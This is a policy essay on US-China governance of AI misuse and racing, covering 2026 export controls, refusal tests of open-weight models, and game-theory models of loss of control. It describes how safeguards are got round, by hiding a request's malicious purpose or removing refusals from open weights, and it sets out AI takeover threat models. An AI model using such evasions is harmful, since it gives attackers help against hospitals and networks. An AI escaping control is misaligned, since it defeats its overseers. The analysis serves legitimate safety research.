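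Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview looks like a measure against misuse. The company gave the model to selected organizations through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their own software. Most Americans had no more access than most foreigners. On June 9 the company launched a model of the same class for general use, Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. These safeguards also sort users by what they ask. But as a company, Anthropic may have had commercial reasons for caution, such as protecting its reputation. Its restraint also did not calm the competition. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the abilities of models like Mythos worried Beijing and prompted Chinese companies to seek their own versions.

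On 12 June, RANE reports, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls that blocked foreigners from using Mythos 5 and Fable. Such an order shuts out a hospital in Berlin but not a criminal in Ohio, so it is better suited to keeping a strategic technology at home than to fighting terrorism. Yet it went further than rivalry with China required, because it also shut out allies. The department revoked the order within a month, according to a trade bulletin of 6 July from the Shenzhen Commerce Development Promotion Center (深圳市商务发展促进中心, 2026).

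The White House's voluntary review framework of August 2026 is better evidence that a state will act alone. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, companies can submit closed models, whose weights they keep private, to the government before release, and the government reviews them on agreed security terms. The framework does not cover Chinese developers, so any burden falls on American companies, and it does not depend on Beijing doing the same. Rivalry does not explain why a government would accept that. The White House also does not plan to publish the text. It would need to if it were trying to reassure Beijing, as a state in a stag hunt would, but not if it were only protecting itself.

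However, the framework places very few demands on companies. Any company can decline to take part, and one of Axios's sources said that those who join want to be in the government's good graces. The framework does not restrict open models after their release. Some experts told Axios that even this could give an advantage to Chinese competitors, many of whose best models are open, so *a* may be small but is not zero. Washington has shown that it will accept a slight competitive disadvantage without reciprocity, but it has not yet done so for a compulsory rule.

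China's measures are harder to interpret because they mix several purposes. On 16 October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and its Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement No. 48, a draft revision of the list of technologies whose export is prohibited or requires permission. The draft would add 40 technologies, 14 of them prohibited and 26 restricted. Twenty-three of the additions concern AI, including large models, computing clusters and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own).

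Two of the AI entries deal with cyberattacks. The draft would prohibit the export of AI technology that generates and mutates malicious code, and would restrict AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities. In an explanation published by CCTV News (央视新闻, 2026), the commerce ministry said that malicious-code technology could be turned against critical infrastructure, defence and government systems, and could endanger both China and humanity as a whole if non-state actors obtained it. The draft would also prohibit the export of technology involving disease-causing microorganisms, for reasons of public health and biosecurity.

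Beijing explicitly cites the danger of misuse, and these entries cover the two fields where uplift causes the most concern. But an official reason is weak evidence by itself, because a government that wanted to keep hacking tools away from Washington could give the same reason.

Other parts of the list have little to do with terrorists. Twelve of the 40 technologies are for making solar panels, and the ministry justifies listing them by their growing use in areas such as spaceflight and defence. Chinese analysts in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) spoke of preventing the outflow of core technologies. The article also reports that the draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence and core government work. Fear of foreign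 intelligence services would be enough to explain those entries.

The draft's treatment of online services is compatible with either motive. A company would be exporting technology if it installed a restricted model on a customer's servers abroad, but not if it let foreigners use the same model through a website, an app or a programming interface. This distinction makes sense for a state guarding its technology, since online customers receive the model's answers but not the model. It makes partial sense as a protection against misuse. An attacker can ask for help online as easily as on his own computer, but the company can see his requests, refuse them and close his account. Export controls do not require the company to do this, so the protection depends on China's domestic rules.

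The draft sets technical thresholds for most of the listed technologies, and the ministry expects the great majority of AI technology to remain freely exportable. Public comment closed on 15 November. From the day of the announcement until a final list takes effect, companies must register before exporting a listed technology. They report mainly the sender, recipient, destination, purpose and expected value. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) relays a report of 22 October, from an account affiliated with state media, that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing. Registration shows officials where the technology is going, but it does not make a model safer.

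The draft is most lenient where controls would cost China most. In July the commerce ministry consulted companies including Alibaba and ByteDance about limiting foreign users' downloads of model weights, according to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*. The October draft would instead give open releases automatic licences and exempt technology already in the public domain. Commercial interests may explain this leniency, because Chinese developers have won users abroad with cheap and increasingly capable models, whereas a ban on exporting malicious-code generators costs them almost nothing. Fear of misuse and a wish to guard technology do not explain it. If both motives matter to Beijing, it has so far acted on them where *k* and *a* are low, as the test would predict of a self-interested state.

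## Where misuse needs more than separate national rules

A state that gains from safeguards against misuse will adopt some of them, but it may stop well short of what would be best for everyone. Its rules may also achieve little if attackers can switch to a foreign model. And a government may want its own spies and soldiers to keep the abilities it denies to criminals.

### Harm to foreigners

The test treats restraint as a yes-or-no choice, but governments also choose how strict to be. Suppose a state chooses a level of safeguards *x* at a cost of *x*²/2, so each further step costs more than the last. The safeguards are worth 6*x* to its own people and 3*x* to people abroad. The state ignores the benefit abroad, called a spillover, when it chooses *x*.

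A state acting alone chooses the level of safeguards, *x*, that maximizes 6*x* − *x*²/2. Each extra unit is worth 6 to the state and costs it about *x*, so it stops at 6. If it counted everyone's benefit, it would maximize 9*x* − *x*²/2 and stop at 9. Going from 6 to 9 would leave the state 4.5 worse off and foreigners 9 better off.

If two identical states face this choice and each benefits from the other's safeguards, the payoffs to each are:

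| | Rival chooses 9 | Rival chooses 6 |
|---|---|---|
| **State chooses 9** | 40.5 | 31.5 |
| **State chooses 6** | 45 | 36 |

Both countries would rather both adopt level 9 safeguards than both adopt level 6, but each does better choosing 6 whatever the other does. Safeguards are therefore a harmony game up to level 6 and a prisoner's dilemma from 6 to 9.

How much the states lose by acting separately depends on where the victims live. In this example, each state still gets 36 out of a possible 40.5. If the safeguards were worth 3*x* at home and 6*x* abroad, each state would stop at 3 and get only 22.5. A country whose companies offer their models worldwide is closer to this second case, because most of the people at risk live elsewhere.

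Some of the harm done abroad also hurts the state responsible. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that a cyber catastrophe blamed on a Chinese model could damage China's reputation, as the Covid pandemic did. A government that fears such blame has a selfish reason to protect foreigners. But investigators would first have to identify the model the attacker used, which is difficult if he ran it on his own machines.

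### The least guarded model

Chan warns of "safety arbitrage", in which attackers look for the least restrictive AI system in either the United States or China. If an American model refuses to help a criminal attack an American hospital, he can try a Chinese one, so the refusal may not protect the hospital.

Economists who study terrorism have seen attackers switch in this way. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler (2023) report in *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* that skyjackings fell steeply in the three years after airports introduced metal detectors in January 1973, but other hostage-taking rose. Terrorists mainly turned to kidnapping, which caused more casualties. Attackers also found ways past the detectors, for instance with plastic guns. When the United States strengthened security at its embassies, attacks on embassy grounds fell, but attacks on diplomats outside them rose.

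A metal detector protects one place, so it can push the danger onto other places. A safeguard on an AI model instead denies attackers a tool, though they may use another tool against the same target. Sandler and Siqueira (2006), in *Global Terrorism*, found that a country deters too much when only its interests at home are at risk and too little when terrorism is globalized. AI safeguards are closer to the globalized case because they protect potential victims everywhere, which suggests that states will do too little.

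Sandler and Siqueira also found that countries always do too little preemption, meaning action against the terrorists themselves, because its benefits also go to other countries. The same probably applies to tracking down people who misuse AI. If an American company helps police arrest a hacking group, it also protects the Chinese companies that the group would have attacked.

In *Interdependent Security*, Kunreuther and Heal (2003) studied protection against a risk that depends on what others do, starting with airline security. An airline that screens its own passengers' bags can still lose a plane to a bomb in a bag transferred from a careless airline. For a wide range of costs and risks, they found two equilibria among identical parties, one in which everyone invests in protection and one in which nobody does.

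A two-country example shows why. Suppose a catastrophic attack would do 100 units of damage to each country, and a second attack would add no more. Each country that leaves its models unguarded creates an independent 40 percent chance of such an attack. If the rival guards its models, a country's own safeguards cut its risk from 40 percent to zero and are worth 40 units. If the rival does not, they cut the risk only from 64 to 40 percent and are worth 24. Safeguards that cost 30 are therefore worth adopting only if the rival adopts them too. In the terms of the test, *h* is 24 and *j* is 16, so the countries are in a stag hunt.

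The same safeguards would be worth less than 9 with three unguarded rivals instead of one. Kunreuther and Heal likewise found that the incentive to invest can approach zero as the number of unprotected parties grows. If every attacker switched to the least guarded model, one country's safeguards would be worth nothing until all the other countries had safeguards too.

Attackers who switch to the least guarded models have usually had to accept less capable ones. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the capability gap for hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares closed models with open-weight ones, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The study found that the Chinese open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through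 most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai published in late August 2026, came even closer than GLM-5.2 had. According to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026), Anthropic tested the model on exploiting software flaws and recorded complete successes in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for its own Mythos Preview. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview in April, so defenders had less than five months before anyone could download a model nearly as good at this task.

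### Abilities that states want for themselves

The United States and China have both renounced biological weapons by treaty, so neither should want a model that helps build them. Hacking is different because both governments break into foreign networks. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) reports that state-aligned Chinese cybersecurity firms have called on the country's developers to build their own "Mythos-class" models.

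A government can keep such a model for itself and still require companies to refuse criminals. The two aims conflict when it finds a flaw in widely used software. It can tell the manufacturer, whose repair will also protect the rival, or keep the flaw secret and use it for spying. If it stays silent, a criminal with a capable model may find the same flaw. Sharing information about hackers is also awkward for a government that employs some of them.

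Talks on giving up these abilities may therefore deadlock. Chan judged that neither side was likely to accept binding limits on its military AI capabilities in Hass and Chan's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, an interview before the May 2026 summit in Beijing. An agreement to keep the abilities from others is more promising. Zheng Lefeng, a Chinese contributor to the Brookings collection, wants the two countries to restrict non-state actors' access to the most dangerous abilities without constraining each other's AI development. But when a company publishes a model's weights, governments and criminals get the same abilities.

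### Kimi K3 and the case for openness

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Within a day it overtook Anthropic's Fable 5 on a widely watched ranking for frontend coding, according to CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Moonshot uploaded the full weights on 27 July.

Nobody can recall a model once others have copied it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that attackers can retrain an open-weight model for harmful tasks, undo its safety training or delete the code that blocks dangerous uses. They may also be able to use the model to find weaknesses in similar closed models, so a release in one country can weaken safeguards in another.

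China has economic reasons for allowing such releases. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, link the policy to China's shortage of computing power. Chinese companies cannot match American spending on hardware, but they can publish a model and let developers around the world improve it. Chinese chipmakers can also adapt their products to it. A product director at Zhipu (now Z.ai) said that openness brought the company fame and was its only way into the American market, where customers do not trust a Chinese company's online service.

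Openness also has diplomatic value. In July, 29 countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, which is based in Shanghai and mainly offers developing countries access to models. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor whom Cheung and Wang quote, expects countries that use the models to accept China's technical standards too. Beijing also sees a security benefit at home, because government offices, banks and the armed forces can run an open-weight model offline on secret data. If China closed its models, it would therefore lose customers and influence, and its progress in chips would slow.

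It is unclear whether the danger to China is large enough to outweigh all that. A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing the weights changes little, because the largest models in his company's line of business need so much computing power that most people could not run them at a scale that threatens China's national security. The United States could, but it already has stronger models. Webster adds that attackers need the expertise to find and exploit vulnerabilities. Anthropic's discoveries with Mythos came from a skilled team with plenty of computing power as well as from the model.

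The argument is sound for an attacker who needs thousands of copies running at once, but many attacks need far fewer. AISI estimated that one long attempt to break into a simulated company network would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices. A human expert would need about 20 hours for the same attack. An attacker can rent enough computing power for a few such attempts. The developer might notice the attacker on its own service, but another company can host the published weights and may not check for misuse.

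The engineer was also talking about threats to China's own national security. A criminal with one rented copy may be no danger to the Chinese state but still be able to shut down a hospital in another country. His argument may explain why China allows the weights to be released, but it does not show that the release is safe for everyone else.

Another explanation, Webster suggests, is that Chinese officials may expect the Americans to encounter any new danger first, because Chinese open-weight models are roughly six months behind the American frontier. The officials could then block the next Chinese release or require specific safeguards. This would work if the danger appeared within those six months, but any model already released would remain public.

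Some Chinese scholars want rules that depend on a model's abilities. At a roundtable in May, convened by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three levels of control. Developers of basic and general-purpose technology would only have to file it with a regulator. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls. Core technology that bears on national security would normally stay closed. Huang Li would forbid the release of any model whose weights someone could use to work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons, or to find flaws in computer systems. Read literally, her rule on computer flaws might have barred the release of Kimi K3.

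These proposals come from scholars and are not law. The draft export controls of October 2026 use the idea of levels but exempt most open releases. Any such scheme also depends on measuring a model's abilities before publication, and CNAS warns that a dangerous model that falls below a badly set threshold would spread worldwide.

### How far safeguards differ

Tests in 2026 found that Chinese open-weight models refuse dangerous requests less often than American closed ones. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published the most detailed comparison. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used several kinds of request:

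| Request | What GLM-5.2 did |
|---|---|
| 30 cyber requests with an openly malicious purpose | It refused most, even when testers used publicly known tricks to get round its safeguards |
| 10 tasks that involved building working attacks on software flaws, without an openly malicious purpose | It never refused |
| Sensitive biology questions | It answered fewer than other Chinese models did, but far more than American models |

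An attacker can therefore get help by leaving out his purpose. The safety nonprofit SaferAI reached a similar conclusion. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test.

CAISI tested the American models with the safeguards that the public encounters, but ran the Chinese models on its own servers, so it did not test any extra protection on Z.ai's online service. The comparison is fair for an attacker who downloads the weights, but it does not separate the effect of a developer's nationality from the effect of publishing the weights. An American company that published its weights would also lose control over its safeguards.

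UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3's safeguards also failed to stop it from attempting cyberattacks. The model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result applies mainly to small, poorly protected organizations.

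Chinese developers have begun to take more care. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, while it tested and strengthened its controls. The company also trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests and monitor its work, according to Baptista and Chen. No agreement required any of this. But two weeks gives defenders little time to prepare, and anyone who has the weights can run the model without the screening and monitoring.

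Outsiders often cannot tell how carefully a company tested its model. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021. It found published safety results for 31 of them, only nine of which had results by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have run other tests privately, but those would not reassure a foreign government.

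### Which agreement fits which gap

Hass and Chan's interview proposes common safety guidelines that would not be legally binding. Such guidelines suit a stag hunt, but they would not move two countries from level 6 to level 9 in the spillover example, because each would still gain by lowering its own level again.

Guidelines also have to cover the publication of model weights, because a common rule on what models should refuse does little if users can remove the refusals. The two countries would need a standard for which abilities a model must lack before a company may publish its weights. Developers can try to meet such a standard by leaving dangerous information out of the training data, one of the techniques that Webster mentions. Cheung and Wang write that the United States has no legal tool for controlling model weights, and that a rule it issued in January 2025 and later rescinded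 would have exempted published weights.

Countries can check compliance with a standard for open-weight models more easily than with most arms agreements, because they can download the models and test them. The British and American institutes published their first results on Kimi K3 a week after its release. But a former American diplomat recalls in Just Security that CAISI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 within a week, and that the results then stayed inside the government for months. Tests after a model's release also come too late for that model, so a standard would work better if companies gave testers access before release. Z.ai's two-week delay would have been long enough for at least a preliminary check.

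Sharing information is a suitable response to attackers who move between countries. Chan suggests sharing examples of malicious prompts, patterns of behaviour and details of the groups involved. He also wants a hotline, because an attacker may make an attack on one country look as if it came from the other. Neither measure requires a government to give up its own hacking tools, though fear of exposing them will limit what it shares.

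The United States and China cannot close every gap by themselves. Cheung and Wang note that developers have made more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, and an attacker can use any of them from a country with no AI rules. Zheng argues that cooperation between the two governments is necessary but far from enough, because attackers will exploit the least regulated system anywhere. Qi Haotian wants them to help developing states build their ability to regulate AI. Doing so is in both countries' interest, much as rich countries had reason to pay for smallpox eradication in poor ones.

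Enforcement is worthwhile only if a state gains by having looser rules than others. This may be true of open weights, because a country that keeps publishing them can win users from one that stops. Cheung and Wang report that by July, people in Washington were discussing a ban on open-weight models from particular countries. Criminals could still download the models, but Chinese developers would lose American customers, so a ban could serve as a penalty for breaking an agreed standard. If it were imposed regardless of their conduct, it would give them no reason to improve their safeguards.

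### Resolution 1540

United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted unanimously in April 2004, is a precedent for obliging every state to control private actors. The vote came a few months after the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan admitted to passing nuclear technology to other countries. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the Charter, which allows it to bind all members, including those that have not joined the relevant treaties.

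The resolution forbids states from supporting non-state actors who seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It requires states to pass and enforce laws against such efforts, track and secure dangerous materials, police their borders and control exports. Each state has these duties regardless of what other states do, so it cannot use weaker rules elsewhere to excuse its own lax ones.

The resolution addresses the weakest link better than it addresses spillovers. It calls for "appropriate effective" measures but lets each state decide what they are. A state with no rules has to adopt some, but a state at level 6 has no clear duty to move to level 9.

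States have been better at reporting than at carrying out the duties. Many missed the six-month deadline for their first report, though more than 180 of the 193 members have since submitted at least one. A committee of the Council compiles the measures that states report, but it has no power to inspect or punish them, and the laws they report may have little effect. The committee's reviews have found lasting gaps, including in the security of biological materials. States can ask for help, but the committee has often struggled to match them with donors. The Council has extended the committee's mandate to 2032.

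Resolution 1540 may already cover some AI tools. It applies to technology on national control lists that could be used to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, so a state could list an AI tool for designing pathogens. The resolution does not cover cyberattacks, but a similar one on AI misuse could. The United States and China could each veto a new resolution, and they would be more likely to support it if it left their own capabilities alone, as Resolution 1540 largely does.

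Such a resolution would be most useful for countries that have few AI rules and host or adapt other countries' models. But physical controls are hard to apply to AI, Zheng notes, because it is cheap to obtain and copy. Customs officers can stop a shipment of centrifuge parts at the border, but a government that bans a published model has to find the copies already on private computers.

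## Loss of control from racing: prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Unlike misuse, loss of control doesn't require an attacker. A developer can cause it by accident, and accidents are more likely in a hurry. Testing a new model takes time, and fixing the faults found takes longer. A state that expects the first country with superintelligence to dominate all the others has a strong reason to skip some of this work. It would also suffer only part of the harm from a mistake, because an AI system that escaped control would threaten every country. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) point out that the state's rivals have reason to fear its success as well as its failure, since a superintelligence under its control would also threaten their survival.

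Racing also reduces safety by making it harder to study AI systems and act on the findings. *Against racing to AGI* considers a race that doubles the speed of progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most or all intellectual tasks. New systems would replace old ones in half the time, so researchers would have half as long to study each generation and use it for safety work. Test results would also be much less useful, because a developer that cannot risk stopping gains little from learning that its model is dangerous.

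*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that companies face a similar pressure even without a rival state. Having AI do a task keeps getting cheaper, but checking the work takes human time, which stays scarce. Companies therefore profit from deploying systems that nobody has properly checked, while the risk spreads to everyone else.

Most people who model the AI race accept that both sides would be safer if both slowed down. They disagree about what a state would do if it knew its rival was holding back. In a prisoner's dilemma it would race anyway, and in a stag hunt it would hold back too.

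### How competition erodes safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, and later modellers have treated it as a starting point. Each team draws a random capability, then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, the result is a disaster for everyone.

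A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. The value of a rival's success depends on what the paper calls enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care which team succeeds, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In a race between two teams with an enmity of 1, each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and neither team knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose complete safety, there is no disaster and each wins half the time, so each has an expected payoff of 0.5. But if one team stays at complete safety, the other does best by cutting its safety level to about 0.82, which lets it win two-thirds of the time and raises its expected payoff to 0.54.

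Both teams have this temptation, and each cut gives the other a reason to cut further. They stop only when both safety levels have fallen to 0.5, where the added risk from a further small cut would cancel out the gain in the chance of winning. The probability of disaster is then 50 percent, and each team can expect a payoff of only 0.25, half of what it would have expected if both had been cautious. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which each team chooses from a range of safety levels instead of between two options.

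The outcome is sensitive to the assumptions. If enmity falls from 1 to 0.5, both teams choose complete safety. They also do so if capabilities range from 0 to 2, because skill then matters more and cutting corners helps a team less. With five teams instead of two, the safety level falls to 0.2 and the probability of disaster rises to 80 percent. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend building trust between teams and encouraging them to merge.

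In the model, information makes the race more dangerous. If each team knows everyone's capability, the probability of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent, because the leading team cuts its precautions whenever the second team is close behind. The probability is also 67 percent if each team knows only its own capability, because a weak team takes more risks to compensate. This result counts against more openness between the United States and China, since openness might reveal that the race is close. But the teams in the model cannot make an agreement, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy would make one harder to reach.

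### The RAND models

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND paper, uses the prisoner's dilemma to study competition between two countries. Each country chooses between a baseline pace of development and an accelerated pace that gives less attention to risk. They choose once, at the same time, and the model assumes that exactly one of them will build AGI.

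The country that builds the AI first gets a payoff of *A*, and the other gets *B*, which is smaller than *A* when being first is an advantage. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by *c*, which represents catastrophic risks such as loss of control.

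A country that accelerates while its rival stays at the baseline raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. That gain is worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), but the country also loses *c*. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is greater than *c*, and in a stag hunt, which the report calls a coordination game, if it is smaller. When the rival accelerates, a country loses *c* whatever it does, so it always does better to accelerate too.

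Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.25, so that the gain from accelerating is 20. The game then depends on the shared cost:

| Shared cost | Both baseline | Baseline alone | Accelerate alone | Both accelerate | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 30 | 70 | 50 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 30 | 60 | 10 | 50 | 30 | Stag hunt |

The report's model allows both games, though its title mentions only one. Governments could turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt by sharing the benefits of AGI or otherwise making second place more valuable, or by making acceleration less likely to win the race. The game would also change if they came to believe that the danger was greater than they had thought. Even in a stag hunt, Abraham and colleagues argue, the United States and China would need ways to share information and verify each other's commitments, because each would accelerate if it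 expected the other to.

A second version of the model runs over many rounds. AGI may arrive in any round, and the game ends when it does. Until then, each country can see what the other did in the last round and respond, for example by accelerating permanently after the other's first breach.

This threat can keep two rivals from accelerating while AGI seems distant and stop working as it gets near. The prisoner's dilemma in the table shows why, if we ignore any profits the countries make along the way. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, a country that accelerates first has a 10 percent chance of getting the 70 for accelerating alone and a 90 percent chance of ending up with the 50 for joint acceleration. On average it gets 52, less than the 60 it would get by keeping to the baseline. If the chance of arrival is 60 percent, it gets 62 on average, so accelerating first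 pays more than the baseline.

Restraint is also easier to sustain if both countries earn higher profits before AGI arrives from steady development than from joint acceleration, especially if they expect AGI to take a long time.

In another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) is less hopeful about repeated play. He also models the United States and China as the two players. In his first game, cooperation brings the highest economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. He then adds the possibility of "wonder weapons" from an AGI breakthrough, repeated play, and the option of a pre-emptive strike, each of which makes the competition worse.

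The two papers may differ because a wonder weapon would make a single round decisive, which violates one of Oye's conditions for cooperation. Root still finds a possible basis for cooperation, similar to the one Abraham and colleagues find. When he includes risks that build up and affect both sides, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of dangerous technology, the two countries may have reason to work together to stop that spread.

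### The case for a stag hunt

Advocates of racing to build superintelligence assume that it would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care most about their own survival. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts these assumptions for the sake of argument and concludes that a state that believed them would not want to race.

An AI system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat the state that built it, so losing control of it would be as bad for that state as military defeat. Assuming that AI could give one state a decisive advantage also makes loss of control more likely. If AI improved gradually, rivals would have time to catch up or attack the project, and no state would get that advantage. It therefore requires a sudden leap in capability, which would leave researchers very little time to work out how to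 control the new system.

A racing state would face two further dangers. A nuclear-armed rival that expected to lose its ability to retaliate might attack data centres and chip factories before the project was finished. If the project succeeded, the few people in charge of it could overpower their country's institutions. Because even a successful racer would run all these risks, Katzke and Futerman conclude that neither the United States nor China would build superintelligence if it believed that the other would not. They call this a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt.

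The argument shows that the danger grows with the military value of superintelligence, but not how large the danger is. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is. The danger to a country's institutions may also fail to deter its leaders, since they might expect to be in charge.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the web forum LessWrong, illustrates the point with payoffs. If neither side builds superintelligence, both get 0. If one side builds it and keeps control, that side gains and the other loses an equal amount. If the side that builds it loses control, both suffer "Doom". When both race, each is equally likely to win the race.

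A state whose rival holds back must weigh the chance of winning against the chance of Doom. If Doom is as bad as winning is good, racing alone stops being attractive when the chance of losing control passes 50 percent. That threshold falls to 10 percent if Doom is nine times as bad and to 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. The race is a prisoner's dilemma below the threshold and a stag hunt above it.

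The post says Elon Musk and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, have put the risk of an AI takeover at 10 percent or more. If those estimates are right, an agreement to hold back could be in both countries' interest. But governments would have to make that agreement, and they may not share the estimates.

### The danger to a lone racer

Abraham and colleagues and the LessWrong post describe essentially the same game, though their titles seem to contradict each other. In both models, a disaster is as likely with one racer as with two, so a state removes no danger by holding back while its rival races. In the sorting test, this means *h* is zero and the entire safety benefit is in *j*, which comes only when both hold back. The race is a stag hunt if *j* is greater than the competitive stake *a*, and a prisoner's dilemma if *j* is smaller.

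Whether racing is a stag hunt depends on how much danger a state faces when it races alone. In the RAND example with a shared cost of 30, the cost might be only 15 if just one country accelerates, because it has nobody to outrun and can take more care. Accelerating alone would then be worth 65 instead of 50, more than the 60 for joint restraint. This would turn the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, even though joint racing would be as dangerous as before.

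Both sides may therefore still be tempted to race even if they are convinced that it is dangerous for both to do so. *Against racing to AGI* illustrates this. It starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4, joint restraint 3, joint racing 2 and restraining alone 0. It then lowers joint racing to 1 because of the catastrophic risks, but racing alone is still worth more than joint restraint, so the game remains a prisoner's dilemma. The game becomes a stag hunt only when the paper also lowers racing alone to 3, because the winner may not gain a decisive advantage, and raises joint restraint to 5, because cooperation brings further benefits.

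Goldstein and Salib (2025) make a different argument for a truce in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot in the head. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, while his opponent starts ten miles away, might reasonably run. If both start level, they would do better to call off the race. Goldstein and Salib argue that the same holds for the United States and China, so the news that a Chinese company had nearly caught up was a reason to race less.

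The example shows why two evenly matched rivals would prefer joint restraint to joint racing. But a runner who kept going after his opponent had walked away would collect $50 million at no risk, so the footrace is a prisoner's dilemma. Goldstein and Salib recognize that each country would worry about the other racing in secret. They propose a joint frontier AI laboratory, so that both countries would get the most powerful systems at the same time. That would remove much of the gain from racing alone, but only if the joint laboratory stayed ahead of any secret project.

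A lone racer might be safer than two competitors. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team facing a completely careful rival cuts its safety level only to 0.82, and the probability of disaster is about 12 percent, compared with 50 percent when both teams compete. Much of the danger in that model comes from competition, so it falls when one side stops competing. Advocates of an American lead often argue similarly that a comfortable lead would give the United States time to be careful.

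Katzke and Futerman doubt that a leader would have that time. If its rivals knew they could not catch up, they might attack, so the leader would have to keep its project secret, which would be hard with such large data centres. A state that broke an agreement would also want to finish before anyone caught it. And if nobody knows how to control a superintelligence at all, a few extra months will not help much. For a state that believes this, racing alone is nearly as dangerous as racing against a competitor, and the race is a stag hunt.

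### Why a stag hunt can still end in a race

The research agenda *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* notes that the players in a stag hunt have to coordinate to reach the cooperative equilibrium. They can reach the uncooperative equilibrium if each simply protects itself.

In the stag hunt example from the sorting test, restraint is worth 13 to a state if its rival also holds back and −5 if the rival races, while racing is worth 10 and 0 in the same two cases. If the rival holds back with probability *p*, restraint is worth 13*p* − 5(1 − *p*) on average and racing is worth 10*p*, so restraint is the better choice only when the state is more than 62.5 percent sure that its rival will hold back.

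The trust threshold varies a great deal from one stag hunt to another. The same calculation gives these results for some published examples:

| Source of the payoffs | Both restrain | Restrain alone | Race alone | Both race | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 11% |
| *Against racing to AGI* | 5 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
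| Sorting test | 13 | −5 | 10 | 0 | 62.5% |

*The Manhattan Trap* prints the payoffs for restraining alone and racing alone in each other's place, which would make the game a harmony game. The table here swaps them back to match the paper's text. None of these numbers is an estimate of real stakes, and *Against racing to AGI* warns readers to pay attention only to the order of its payoffs. But a government cannot work out from the order alone how much trust it needs.

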